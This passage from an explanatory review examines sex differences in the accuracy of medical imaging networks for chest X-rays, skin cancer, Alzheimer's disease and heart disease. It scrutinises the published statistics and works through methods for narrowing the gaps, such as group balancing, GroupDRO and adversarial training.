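When a network moves to a new hospital, the patients, the equipment and the habits of the doctors who write the reports can all change. Yang and colleagues trained a network by standard methods to recognise "No Finding" in CheXpert, from Stanford, and then tested it on MIMIC-CXR, from Boston. The share of sick patients it classified as healthy was almost the same in men and women on CheXpert, but 3.2 percentage points higher in women on MIMIC-CXR.

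The team broke this gap down into parts. Writing W and M for the shares of sick women and sick men declared healthy, the breakdown is

W − M in Boston = (W − M at Stanford) + (rise in W) − (rise in M)

Moving the network to a new hospital raised the share of sick people it declared healthy by 3.9 percentage points in women and 0.8 points in men. That is another 39 women and 8 men for every 1,000 sick people of each sex.

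The published figures add up only if one sign is reversed. The two rises differ by 3.1 points, and the article gives the gap at Stanford as −0.1. If this means that women had the lower rate, the gap in Boston should be 3.0 points, and even the most favourable rounding would bring it only to the edge of what rounds to 3.2. More likely, −0.1 is the men's rate minus the women's, so women were already 0.1 points worse off at Stanford and the total is exactly 3.2. On either reading, nearly all of the gap appeared with the move.

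So a test at Stanford would have given a hospital in Boston false reassurance. But much of the gap in Boston may come from the patients there or their labels, rather than from a bias hidden in the network, and would then appear with almost any network. In a similar comparison by Glocker and colleagues (third row of their table above), a network trained on CheXpert also had no gap on that dataset and one of about 2 points on MIMIC-CXR. A network trained on MIMIC-CXR had about the same gap there.

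Different disease rates can't easily explain it here, because the "No Finding" label is almost equally common in both sexes in CheXpert, the dataset the network was trained on. The sick women in Boston may have had milder or less visible disease than the sick men, so their X-rays looked more like those of healthy people. Or the labels may contain different errors for women and men. Neither study tested these explanations.

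A threshold that works at Stanford may also be unsuitable in Boston, because about 10% of CheXpert images have the "No Finding" label, compared with about 40% in MIMIC-CXR. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the *Nature Medicine* study, shows that the network's balance between detecting disease and avoiding false alarms shifted in both sexes after the move. A hospital can correct this by choosing a new threshold with its own images. That probably wouldn't remove the whole sex gap, since Glocker's team still found one after setting their thresholds to give the same overall rate of missed disease in each test.

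### Does fairness at home predict fairness elsewhere?

A single transfer could be unusual, so Yang and colleagues also tested their MIMIC-CXR networks on images from other hospitals, combining five collections: CheXpert, NIH, PadChest, a pneumothorax dataset called SIIM, and VinDr from Vietnam. Networks with higher overall AUROCs on MIMIC-CXR generally had higher AUROCs on the external images too, but those that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR were not generally fairer on the external images.

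For each of the sixteen combinations of label and patient group, the team calculated the correlation between a network's fairness gap on MIMIC-CXR and its gap elsewhere. In five combinations, the correlation was negative, so networks that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR tended to be less fair on the new images. In three more, it was positive but below 0.5. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age, which made the gap on MIMIC-CXR an excellent guide to the gap elsewhere, but −0.50 for pneumothorax in a comparison of white men with Black women.

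This is a problem for a developer who has data from only one hospital but wants a network that will be fair at others. The obvious rule is to pick the network with the smallest gap on the developer's own data. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules, always choosing among networks with an overall AUROC close to that of the best network from standard training. They applied each rule in 42 settings, each a combination of an external dataset, a label and a way of grouping patients. In each setting, they compared the chosen network's gap on the external data with the smallest gap of any available network.

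The best rule was to choose the network from which a probe predicted the patient's group least accurately. On average, this led to smaller gaps on external images than choosing the network with the smallest gap on the original data. Choosing the network with the lowest probe AUROC also did better than choosing by the gap on the original data. Among the training methods, DANN, which removes information about the group from the features, had the smallest average gap on external images.

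This is consistent with the finding that encoding sex does no harm by itself, because information that is harmless at one hospital may do harm at another. Alloula and colleagues derived a limit on how differently a network can treat men and women, and the limit is lower when the network's features contain few traces of sex. This protection is incomplete, since a probe may miss complicated patterns, and features that don't reveal sex in one hospital's images may do so in another's.

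The evidence for the rule is also weaker than it looks. The article reports a p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ for the comparison with the obvious rule, but there were only 42 settings, many of which shared images and networks. As in the CheXzero study, the calculation appears to count resamples as new data. The 42 settings also mix age, race and sex, so a better average doesn't show that the rule works for sex.

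Removing all information about a patient's sex is not always desirable. Yang and colleagues give the example of breast cancer, where sex affects a patient's risk. They argue that in such cases a network should rely on sex as much as its true effect justifies, and that whoever deploys the network should decide how much that is. For pneumothorax or fluid around the lungs, they think sex has at most an indirect influence, which may vary from place to place.

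### Large pretrained models

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network trained on a very broad collection of images, and add a small output for each task rather than train a new network for each disease. Foundation models have learned from more hospitals and more varied patients, so they might be fairer. The FairMedFM benchmark, described in a later section, compares many of them, and other studies have examined single models more closely.

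Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, tested a chest X-ray model from Google. Google had trained it on everyday photographs and then on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. Outside researchers could send in images and receive feature vectors, but Google did not release the network. Glocker's team trained three kinds of disease classifier on the vectors for CheXpert images and compared them with the DenseNet-121 network from their earlier paper.

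The Google model's features separated men from women much more clearly than the DenseNet's did. The sexes differed significantly in all four main directions of variation in the Google model's features, and in none of the DenseNet's. Some of the Google model's directions also separated sick patients from healthy ones, as one would expect if the diagnosis depended partly on sex.

The team then measured performance with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. For "No Finding", J in women was 6.8 to 7.8% below the average of all the patient groups, depending on which output they used. These differences are relative, so if the average were 0.55, a J 7% below it would be about 0.51. For fluid around the lungs, J was 10.7 to 11.6% below average in Black patients.

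The smaller network also had this problem. According to the team's earlier paper, its J for "No Finding" was 0.58 in women and 0.62 in men on a CheXpert test set resampled in the same way, which puts women about 3% below the average of the groups. The Google model seems to have roughly doubled this existing disadvantage, and it was also less accurate overall, especially for an enlarged heart.

The comparison favours the DenseNet in one respect, because the team trained all of its filters on CheXpert, the dataset used for the test, but could train only the final outputs of the Google model. Adjusting the whole Google model might have changed the result. Still, Google intended people to use the model this way, so the disadvantage is relevant to anyone who did. Other large models may not share it, since the nine that Lotfinia and colleagues tested showed no significant sex difference in AUROC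 on CheXpert. Those nine could still have a gap in J, which depends on a threshold.

Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero, which had learned from the images and reports in MIMIC-CXR, with a DenseNet trained on disease labels. On MIMIC-CXR, the two had almost the same overall AUROC for "No Finding" (0.85 for CheXzero and 0.84 for the DenseNet), but CheXzero had consistently smaller gaps between groups. On CheXpert, NIH, PadChest and VinDr, the DenseNet generally had the smaller gaps. In this comparison, learning from reports instead of disease labels did not produce fairness that carried over to new hospitals.

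Some of the large sex gaps measured in CheXzero may be unreliable. The largest on PadChest was for multiple nodules in the lungs, where the share of missed cases differed by 24.1 percentage points between men and women. The reported 95% confidence interval is 22.5 to 26.0 points, but only 102 images had this finding. If about half came from women, chance alone could shift the difference by nearly 20 points in either direction, so the true gap could be small.

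CheXzero accepts text as well as images, so the team also tried mentioning the patient's sex in the question, for example by asking about "the female patient". This reduced gaps between groups for lung opacity and "No Finding", but not for pneumonia.

General-purpose chatbots also accept text and images, and doctors may describe the patient to them before asking for a diagnosis. The 2026 review *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* notes that most earlier fairness research does not directly address this combination of text and images. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) tested three such models from 2025: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

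They used 286 diagnostic puzzles from the journal *Radiology*, leaving out diseases that mainly affect one sex. For each case, they wrote eight versions of the medical history that differed only in the patient's stated sex and race. The models received the history with either the images or a written description of them. The team phrased the request in three ways and repeated everything three times, which produced 123,552 answers.

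Of 72 comparisons between men and women, four were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about that many, since 5% of 72 is 3.6 and the team did not correct for the number of tests. Three of the four favoured women, and in all four the difference in accuracy was below 4 percentage points. The results for race were similar, with 10 significant differences out of 216 comparisons, where about 11 would be expected by chance. Horiuchi and colleagues conclude that the models showed racial and sex biases and that asking them to reason step by step may help. There were three significant differences by sex with the basic request, one when the models had to repeat the diagnosis ten times and reconcile the results, and none with step-by-step reasoning. These numbers are too small to support either conclusion.

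The study is still a good test of whether the stated sex affects accuracy, because the images and all other details stayed the same. Changing the word "male" to "female" seemed to have little effect on these models' accuracy. The study can't show whether the models are less accurate on women's images than on men's, because each image came from the same patient whichever sex the text stated. The models were also much weaker when they had to interpret the images themselves. GPT-5 was right in about 81% of cases when given a written description of the findings, but in only about 50% when given the images. The cases had been publicly available for years, so the models may also have seen some of the answers in training.

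## Skin, brain and heart images

Networks that detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans have done better on women than on men, and so have some networks for skin cancer and narrowed heart arteries. In other studies of skin and heart images, networks did better on men or showed no clear difference. Many of these studies tested their networks on only a few dozen sick patients of each sex, so the size of most gaps is uncertain.

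### Melanoma and a nearly balanced training set

In *Risk of Training Diagnostic Algorithms on Data with Demographic Bias* (2020), Abbasi-Sureshjani, Raumanns and colleagues trained a CNN to recognise melanoma, the most lethal form of skin cancer. The dermoscopic images, close-ups taken through a lighted magnifier, came from a 2017 competition of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). The training set was nearly balanced, with 886 men and 858 women. On a test set of 283 men and 270 women, the AUROC was 0.76 in men and 0.90 in women, a sex gap of −0.14.

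The article gives no margin of error. If about a fifth of the test images showed melanoma, chance could shift the gap by roughly 0.10 in either direction. The advantage for women is therefore probably real in these data, but it could be much smaller than 0.14. The network also did better on patients aged 60 or over (0.84) than on younger ones (0.76).

The team found the sex gap somewhat surprising because the data were so balanced. They suggested that age and sex affect how hard a lesion is to diagnose. For example, men and women tend to get different subtypes of melanoma.

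They also tried adversarial training to remove signs of sex from the features. One version narrowed the AUROC gap from 0.15 to 0.05, but it did so by lowering the AUROC in both sexes, from 0.91 to 0.78 in women and from 0.76 to 0.73 in men. Another version left both values almost unchanged.

### Varying the share of women in skin images

Three members of this team later studied the question again with more data. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Ralf Raumanns and three colleagues started from about 70,000 ISIC images. They kept only one image per patient, which left 35,884 lesions, 7,074 of them malignant. They then used linear programming, which finds the largest total that satisfies a set of constraints, to select training sets with exact proportions of men and women.

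The seven sets were 0, 5, 25, 50, 75, 95 and 100% women. Each had about 3,500 training images, half of them malignant, and equal numbers of patients above and below 60 within each sex. The team trained a ResNet-50 on each set, tested it on 1,264 images balanced by sex, and repeated the experiment with five random selections.

With standard training, the networks did better on men when women made up 0, 5 or 25% of the training set. At 50, 75 and 95% women, the networks did about equally well on both sexes. They did better on women only when the training set contained no men. The team concludes that sex gaps in performance on these images come mainly from imbalance in the training data.

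Imbalance can't be the whole explanation, because it affected men and women differently. With about 180 images of men among 3,500, the network performed as well on men as on women, but with the same number of images of women, it performed much better on men. The researchers suggest that networks tend to overfit to cues specific to men, such as body hair, though they did not test this. Two other training methods, one adversarial and one that had the network predict sex as well as cancer, did little to improve performance on women when most of the training images came from men.

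The balanced result also conflicts with the gap of −0.14 that Abbasi-Sureshjani and colleagues found in images from the same archive. The men and women in that earlier study may have differed in age or in how many had melanoma, whereas the later study controlled for age and the share of malignant lesions. The later study also counted skin cancers other than melanoma. The earlier gap may therefore reflect which patients were in the competition's images more than any general difference in men's skin.

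To study age, Raumanns's team built three kinds of training set, weighted towards younger patients, weighted towards older patients or spread evenly over five age bands. All had equal numbers of men and women. Whichever set the network had trained on, AUROC was highest in patients aged 50 or under and tended to fall with age. Even when the youngest band supplied only 5% of the training images, it still had the highest AUROC. The researchers think that wrinkles and uneven pigment in older skin hide the signs of cancer. If so, age bias differs from sex bias, because collecting more images of older people would not remove the cause. But the 2020 study found better results in older patients, so the pattern may not hold for every selection of skin images.

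### The same networks on other skin images

Raumanns's team also tested the trained networks, without any adjustment, on two external datasets. PAD-UFES-20 contains smartphone photographs from Brazil, of which the team used 1,179. DERM7PT contains 1,011 dermoscopic cases from Italy. AUROC fell considerably on both datasets, and it fell more on the smartphone photographs than on the dermoscopic images.

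The training mix also had a weaker effect on the Brazilian and Italian images. On the original ISIC images, raising the share of women had generally improved results for women and worsened them for men. This pattern was less pronounced on the Brazilian photographs, and on the Italian images results for the two sexes stayed much closer together whatever the mix. A developer who measured the sex gap only on ISIC images would have expected a larger effect on the other two sets. The smaller gaps are not necessarily an improvement, because when a network performs poorly on everyone, there is less room for a difference between the sexes.

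Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and sex differences in skin cancer detection*, trained on the Brazilian photographs themselves. They compared a ResNet-50 with logistic regression, a much simpler model that adds up weighted measurements and converts the sum into a probability. Its ten measurements followed dermatologists' checklists, such as how asymmetric a lesion is, how irregular its border is and whether it has a bluish-white veil.

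The team varied the share of women in the training data from 0 to 100% in steps of 25 points and found no significant effect on either model. The table gives averages over all the mixes.

| Model | Accuracy, men | Accuracy, women | AUROC, men | AUROC, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 68.4% | 68.2% | 0.727 | 0.745 |
| CNN | 68.7% | 65.0% | 0.758 | 0.716 |

The CNN did significantly better on men (p = 0.007 for AUROC), while the logistic regression showed no significant difference. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the simpler model is more robust. Checklist features leave out most of the image, including hair and background, so the model has fewer possible shortcuts.

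The p-value overstates the evidence for a gap in the CNN. Because of limited computing power, the team tested the CNN on only two sets of 104 patients, which contained at most 104 women, half of them with cancer. The team calculated the p-value as if the results of 50 networks were separate observations, but all 50 were tested on the same patients. With so few patients, chance could shift the difference in AUROC by about 0.13 in either direction, three times the gap of 0.042.

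The photograph dataset also had errors. The team found 45 cases in which two patients shared a lesion number, as well as identical images filed under different numbers. The dataset's creators confirmed the mistakes, and the team corrected those it found.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that smartphone photographs may produce larger sex gaps than dermoscopic images because lesions are harder to see in them. But among these skin studies with roughly balanced training sets, the 2020 study found the largest gap, and it used dermoscopic images. Pedersen and colleagues also reverse that study's result when they cite it, reporting a higher AUROC for men when it was higher for women.

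### Alzheimer's disease in brain scans

Their design came from *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging*, a study of Alzheimer's disease by Eike Petersen and a Danish team. The study used MRI scans of 1,497 people from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a long-running research project. Of these, 335 had Alzheimer's, 648 were healthy, and 514 had mild cognitive impairment, meaning problems with memory or thinking that fall short of dementia. About half of this last group developed Alzheimer's within five years.

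The team trained a CNN on whole scans and compared it with a logistic regression that used only the patient's age, the volume inside the skull, and the volumes of the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex, two brain areas involved in memory. Each training set had 379 people, some with Alzheimer's and some without, and the share of women again ranged from 0 to 100%. The team then tested the models on 100 other people from these two groups, and on everyone with mild impairment to see whether the models could predict who would get worse.

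The logistic regression performed significantly better than the CNN, and the mix of men and women did not significantly affect its performance. It also did slightly but significantly better on women than on men. Since this model has no learned image filters, the advantage for women in these data can't come only from something specific to CNNs.

The CNN, by contrast, tended to improve for both sexes as the share of women rose. The improvement was significant only in the people with mild impairment, where accuracy rose for both sexes and AUROC rose for men.

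The Danish team proposes that the stage of disease at diagnosis may explain this. Women may show stronger cognitive decline than men with the same amount of brain damage. If so, doctors would diagnose women earlier, and the network would learn subtler signs of the disease from their scans. This explanation fits the improvement in people with mild impairment, whose scans presumably show subtle signs too. It explains less well why the models did better on women, because early disease should be harder to see. The team also cites evidence that the disease advances faster in women once doctors suspect it, which could make the disease easier to see.

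Age could also have contributed. The women who had Alzheimer's or later developed it were 72.0 years old on average, compared with 75.7 for the men. Healthy brains also shrink with age, so a younger patient may be easier to distinguish from a healthy person.

### An age-matched comparison

In *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease detection*, Klingenberg, Stark and colleagues (2023) also used ADNI, but removed the age difference between women and men. They randomly discarded people until each five-year age band had as many women as men, among both the patients and the healthy people. This left 432 people, 126 of them with Alzheimer's. The researchers split the data in ten different ways and trained five CNNs on each split. The table gives the average results. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

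| Measure | Men | Women | Sex gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.862 | 0.950 | −0.088 |
| Sensitivity | 71.1% | 83.8% | −12.7 points |
| Specificity | 87.0% | 91.4% | −4.4 points |
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 87.6% | −8.5 points |

The networks missed more disease and raised more false alarms in men than in women, so a threshold that suits women better can't explain the gap.

Klingenberg and colleagues then used three standard clinical scores to check whether the women were more ill. Two of the scores did not differ significantly between the sexes. On the third, men with Alzheimer's scored significantly worse than women in six of the ten divisions of the data, which should have made the men easier to diagnose.

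Next they looked at which parts of the brain influenced the networks. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes a network's output backwards through its layers until every point in the scan has a share. In both sexes, the largest shares went to the hippocampus and nearby areas, where Alzheimer's is known to cause damage, so there was no sign that the networks relied on an obvious shortcut. But the shares varied 10 to 30% more between male patients than between female patients.

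The team discusses two main explanations. First, men's brains may tolerate more damage before symptoms appear. A man whom the study counts as healthy because he does well on cognitive tests might already have some of the changes that the network associates with Alzheimer's. This overlap would make healthy and sick men harder to tell apart, and clinical scores would not reveal it. Second, the disease may take more varied forms in men. The team cites earlier work in which women with Alzheimer's formed a single group on biological and clinical measures, while men fell into two groups.

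Greater tolerance of damage could explain the extra false alarms in men, but it doesn't explain the missed cases well. If men need more damage to develop symptoms, men with a diagnosis should have more damage than women with one, and the network should miss fewer of them. Variety explains both errors better, because a network has more to learn if a disease has several forms, and this one had only 45 men with Alzheimer's to learn from in each division. Measurements of amyloid and tau, two proteins that build up in Alzheimer's disease, could help decide between the explanations, and Klingenberg and colleagues recommend them for future work.

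The reported p-value for balanced accuracy is about two in a million, but this test also treats 50 overlapping networks as independent. Each test set had only about nine women and nine men with Alzheimer's. A rough margin of error based on the number of people instead of the number of networks is ±8 percentage points, which makes the 8.5-point gap only just significant.

The study had no external test. The Danish study also found an advantage for women, but it used data from the same project, ADNI, and may have included many of the same people. It is still unknown whether networks detect Alzheimer's better in women in other datasets.

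### Heart disease

In *Sex-Related Performance Disparities in Convolutional Neural Networks for Imaging-Based Assessment*, Mudrik, Dodge and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on CNNs used to detect narrowed coronary arteries or poor blood supply to the heart muscle. They searched five databases up to June 2026 for studies that reported performance by sex or examined whether sex affected a network's errors. Only nine studies qualified, and these used chest X-rays, several kinds of CT scan, and SPECT, which uses a radioactive tracer to show blood flow to the heart muscle.

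The networks generally performed similarly in men and women, with exceptions in both directions. For example, networks that measured calcium in the coronary arteries from combined PET and CT scans had higher error rates in men. Automated readings of CT angiograms, which show the arteries after an injection of dye, also had different kinds of errors in men and women. Mudrik and colleagues attribute many of the remaining differences to unbalanced data and to flaws in the diagnoses used as the correct answers.

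In one of the nine studies, a change to the training data improved calibration in women and reduced false positives. Researchers often train SPECT networks on people who have also had invasive angiography, because that procedure shows whether the arteries are blocked. Doctors mostly reserve it for high-risk patients, so a network trained on them tends to overestimate risk in everyone else. Sampling healthy patients more often during training, regardless of sex, improved the Brier score from 0.124 to 0.084 in women at other hospitals and from 0.121 to 0.104 in all patients together. Women probably gained more because fewer of them have blocked arteries, so an overestimate of risk affects more of them.

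In one clear case, networks that read invasive angiograms performed worse in men. Avram, Olgin and colleagues (2023) built *CathAI*, a chain of four networks that finds the coronary arteries in X-ray videos and estimates how narrow they are. They trained it on examinations from San Francisco and tested it on 1,734 arteries. The table shows how well it identified arteries that doctors had judged to be at least 70% blocked.

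| Measure | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.830 | 0.890 |
| Sensitivity | 78.6% | 80.2% |
| Specificity | 70.6% | 78.9% |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 47.7% | 35.6% |

The difference in AUROC was significant (p = 0.02). Yet a positive result was more likely to be wrong for a woman, because severe narrowing was less common in women. The published figures imply that about one in four of the men's arteries was severely narrowed, compared with one in eight of the women's. The system therefore appears to serve women better if judged only by the first row, but worse if judged only by the last.

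The sensitivities for men and women need some caution, because both are higher than the 74.5% that Avram and colleagues report for all patients together. The overall figure should fall between the two, so the figures by sex probably come from a different threshold. The AUROCs are unaffected because they don't depend on a threshold. The labels were doctors' visual estimates, which can differ considerably between doctors, so label errors could explain part of the gap if they were more common in men.

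In another heart study, the sex with the larger error depended on the dataset. *A novel algorithm developed using machine learning and a J-ACCESS database* compares a neural network's scores for defects in blood supply on SPECT images with experts' scores. The mean squared error was 0.180 in the male dataset and 0.554 in the female one. In the combined dataset, it was 0.275 for men and 0.219 for women. Much of the large error in the female dataset came from the most severe defects, where it reached 1.842. If few women had defects that severe, a few patients could have produced most of the difference.

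### How much a finding of "no difference" can show

The review found that, overall, CNNs for heart disease perform similarly in men and women, but this is reassuring only if the nine studies could have detected a difference. If a network's true sensitivity were 85% in men and 75% in women, a study with 50 sick patients of each sex would find a statistically significant gap only about one time in four. Several small studies could therefore all report no significant difference even if each network missed noticeably more disease in women.

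A confidence interval is more informative than a statement that a difference is "not significant". Pedersen and colleagues found no significant sex difference in skin cancer detection with logistic regression. Given the number of test patients, their results are compatible with anything from an AUROC about 0.10 higher in women to one about 0.07 higher in men. That range includes gaps larger than the one they found in their CNN, so the study can't establish that the simpler model is fairer. Raumanns's team ran no significance tests and reported most of their results by sex in graphs without confidence intervals, so it is hard to tell which of the smaller differences are real.

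Training set size may also explain some of the disagreement about skin cancer. Raumanns's team contrasts its results with an earlier study of a commercial network, which found no significant sex difference although most of the training images came from men. That network had learned from more than 150,000 dermoscopic images, over 40 times as many as each of the team's training sets contained. Even a small share of images from women could amount to thousands in a collection that large, so finding no gap there does not contradict the gaps found in networks trained on small, mostly male sets.

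Selective reporting is harder to account for. Abbasi-Sureshjani and colleagues examined the 65 papers on diagnosis from a leading medical imaging conference in 2018. Twelve described the patients' age or sex, and ten of these were about the brain. Only three evaluated or discussed their results with respect to such characteristics. If heart research is similar, the nine studies in the review cover a small and possibly unusual fraction of the networks researchers have built.

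The direction of the resulting error is unclear, because a team that finds a large gap may publish it as an interesting result or omit it because it makes the network look bad. Results by sex can also be easy to overlook. Avram and colleagues report theirs in one sentence and two table rows, and their abstract gives only overall performance, so a reviewer who searched abstracts for sex differences would miss the lower AUROC in men.

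## The methods for correcting a gap

A developer who finds a sex gap can change the training data, the training procedure or the finished network. Each method suits a particular cause, but the developer often doesn't know what caused the gap. Suppose a hospital trains a network to detect fluid around the lungs on 10,000 X-rays, 7,000 of men and 3,000 of women. The fluid appears in 20% of the men's images and 10% of the women's. Partway through training, the average loss is 0.30 for men and 0.50 for women, so the overall average is 0.36. Reducing the men's loss by a given amount lowers this overall average more than twice as much as reducing the women's loss by the same amount.

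### Balancing and reweighting

Group balancing changes how often the network trains on each image. If a training set has 7,000 images of men and 3,000 of women, the developer draws half of every batch from the women's images, so each woman's image comes up 2.33 times as often as each man's (7,000 / 3,000). Discarding 4,000 of the men's images would give the same proportions but waste data.

Reweighting leaves the sampling unchanged and multiplies each image's loss by the inverse of its group's share of the data. If 70% of the images are from men and 30% from women, the weights are 1 / 0.7 = 1.43 for men and 1 / 0.3 = 3.33 for women. Dividing both by the number of groups, two, gives 0.71 and 1.67, which makes the average weight across images 1. The total loss is then 0.40, the unweighted average of the two groups' losses, 0.30 and 0.50.

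Both methods need each patient's recorded sex during training but not afterwards. Neither removes the link between sex and disease, since 20% of the men and 10% of the women are still sick. The developer can remove it by balancing the four combinations of sex and diagnosis.

| Group | Images | Weight when balancing by sex | Weight when balancing by sex and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick men | 1,400 | 0.71 | 1.79 |
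| Healthy men | 5,600 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Sick women | 300 | 1.67 | 8.33 |
| Healthy women | 2,700 | 1.67 | 0.93 |

The weights in the last column make sick patients count for half of each sex, so a patient's sex no longer helps to predict the disease. But the network will overestimate risk in real patients, so the hospital has to recalibrate its scores. The 300 images of sick women also carry a quarter of the total weight. If 30 of them are mislabeled, they make up 0.3% of the images but 2.5% of the weight.

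Balancing and reweighting by the same groups minimise the same average in theory, but they can behave very differently when a group is tiny. *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (Lee, Puyol-Anton and colleagues, 2025) compared them on networks that outline the heart in MRI scans, trained on 15 Black and 4,221 white people. With standard training, overlap with experts' outlines, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.050 higher for white people. Sampling Black people more often reduced this gap to 0.003, but reweighting widened it to 0.059.

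One possible reason is that most batches contained no Black people, and those batches had almost no weight. With 30% women, the weights are much less extreme, so the two methods should give similar results. On 84 patients from a London hospital, the standard network had a gap of only 0.007, and oversampling increased it to 0.012. Neither gap was statistically significant.

Balancing and reweighting are meant for cases where the network does worse on women because their images count for too little in training. If the cause is fainter signs of disease in women or less accurate labels, showing the network the same 3,000 images more often adds no information.

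### Generated X-rays

Another way to balance the example is to generate 4,000 additional X-rays of women. A diffusion model learns to do this by removing noise. During training, the developer mixes real images with random noise,

noisy image = √a · image + √(1 − a) · noise

where a falls from almost 1 to almost 0 over many steps, and the model learns to predict the noise. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by a text such as "Chest X-ray of a 55-year-old female patient showing pneumonia".

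Rehman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*, adapted Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose image generator, to produce chest X-rays. They turned CheXpert's labels into captions and trained about 2.4 million added weights, leaving the model's original 860 million unchanged. They then generated about 84,000 images, 6,000 for each label, and trained classifiers on these together with CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and NIH images. As the share of generated images rose from 0 to 100%, the AUROC gap between the sexes fell from 0.030 to 0.003 in their ResNet-50 model, and the overall AUROC rose from 0.911 to 0.932.

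These figures are hard to reconcile with others in the article. In the main fairness comparison, the ResNet-50 model had a gap of 0.011 and an average AUROC of 0.898. A rival method had the same gap but much lower AUROCs. The ResNet-50 model's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.86 on the three real datasets and 0.902 on generated images, so the gap may come from a test on generated images, although Rehman and colleagues describe their tests as using real ones. Only about 10% of the generated images had demographic information attached, so something other than balancing by sex may have narrowed the gap.

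A generator's only information about women's chests comes from the images it was trained on. If those were the hospital's 3,000 X-rays of women, it may reproduce their label errors, or draw a chest drain whenever the caption mentions pneumothorax. Rehman and colleagues also found that their model performed poorly on requests for severe disease or for a pacemaker in a particular place. A stricter test uses images from a hospital that supplied none of the training data. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* applies this test, training a generator and classifiers on 201,055 CheXpert images and testing on 17,723 from NIH.

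### Editing sex out of the image

If the diagnostic network uses sex as a shortcut, the developer can try to remove the signs of sex from every X-ray before training. Solomon, Alsahag and Mohammadi Ziabari (2026) tested this on the NIH images in *Hybrid Vision-Transformer—GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*. Their editing network compresses an X-ray into a list of features and rebuilds it with a different setting for sex. A setting of 0 keeps the patient's sex, 1 switches it, and 0.5 aims for an image that looks like neither. They trained the editing network to preserve the rest of the image and to produce pictures that another network can't distinguish from real X-rays.

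At the neutral setting, the AUROC of a separate network that predicts sex fell from 0.997 to 0.83, so the images still contained much information about sex. The table shows the median performance across 15 labels for networks trained on different versions of the images.

| Training images | AUROC in the worse-served sex | Difference between the sexes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.760 | 0.031 |
| Balanced sampling | 0.749 | 0.030 |
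| Edited by the new editor | 0.746 | 0.026 |
| Edited by an older, convolutional editor | 0.486 | 0.022 |

The new editor narrowed the gap by 0.005 but lowered the AUROC of the worse-served sex by 0.014, which is levelling down. The network with the smallest gap performed no better than chance. Hu and colleagues, who devised the older editor, reported a gap of 0.006 and an AUROC of 0.776 in the worse-served sex, but Solomon and colleagues could not reproduce these results. The methods did not differ statistically significantly in how evenly they served patient groups, and the study used only one dataset.

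### Training for the worst-served group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) changes the objective from the average loss to the largest group loss. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave a practical way to train networks like this. Each group has a weight q, and the weights always add up to 1. At each step, a group's weight grows according to its current loss:

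new q for a group = old q × exp(η × loss in that group), divided by the sum over all groups

Suppose both weights start at 0.5 in the example, with a large step size of η = 1 to make the change visible.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Old weight × exp(loss) | 0.5 × 1.350 = 0.675 | 0.5 × 1.649 = 0.824 |
| New weight | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The network then adjusts its filters to reduce 0.45 × (men's loss) + 0.55 × (women's loss). With a smaller step size of 0.01, the women's weight would rise only to 0.5005 after one step, but it would reach 0.88 after 1,000 steps if the losses stayed the same. GroupDRO keeps raising the women's weight as long as their loss is higher, whereas reweighting uses fixed weights based on the number of images in each group.

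The groups should usually combine sex and diagnosis. In the example, 90% of the women are healthy, so a network could have a low average loss for women and still miss many of the sick ones.

GroupDRO does little if the network can memorise its training images, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. Sagawa and colleagues showed this with a network that predicts hair colour from photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men, so the network could use sex as a shortcut. With ordinary settings, accuracy in the worst group was 41.1% for both standard training and GroupDRO. A much stronger penalty on large weights prevented memorisation. GroupDRO then reached 86.7% accuracy in the worst group and 93.5% on average, compared with 37.8% and 95.8% for standard training.

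Simple balancing achieved most of this gain. When the researchers tuned each method separately, worst-group accuracy was 47.8% with standard training, 83.3% with balancing and 88.9% with GroupDRO. The shortcut was also unusually clear, and hair colour in a photograph is easier to label than disease on an X-ray.

GroupDRO relies on the assumption that giving the worst-served group more weight in training will improve the network's performance on that group. If women's loss is high because their labels are wrong, the method increases the weight of those labels, and the network may learn the errors. Reducing men's loss also does not improve the method's objective while women's loss is higher, so men may lose accuracy without any benefit to women.

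### Adversarial training

Adversarial training gives the network a second output that predicts the patient's sex from the feature vector z. This output learns to predict sex as well as it can, while the filters learn to make that difficult. The filters change to minimise

disease loss − λ × sex loss

where λ sets how strongly training discourages signs of sex. A step of training changes each filter weight w by

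w ← w − μ × (slope of the disease loss − λ × slope of the sex loss)

Here μ is the step size, and a slope is how fast a loss rises as w rises. Suppose increasing w lowers both losses, with a slope of −0.20 for disease and −0.50 for sex. At λ = 0.1 the bracket is −0.15, so w increases and the network keeps the useful feature. At λ = 0.5 the bracket is +0.05, so w decreases and the network loses some of its ability to detect disease.

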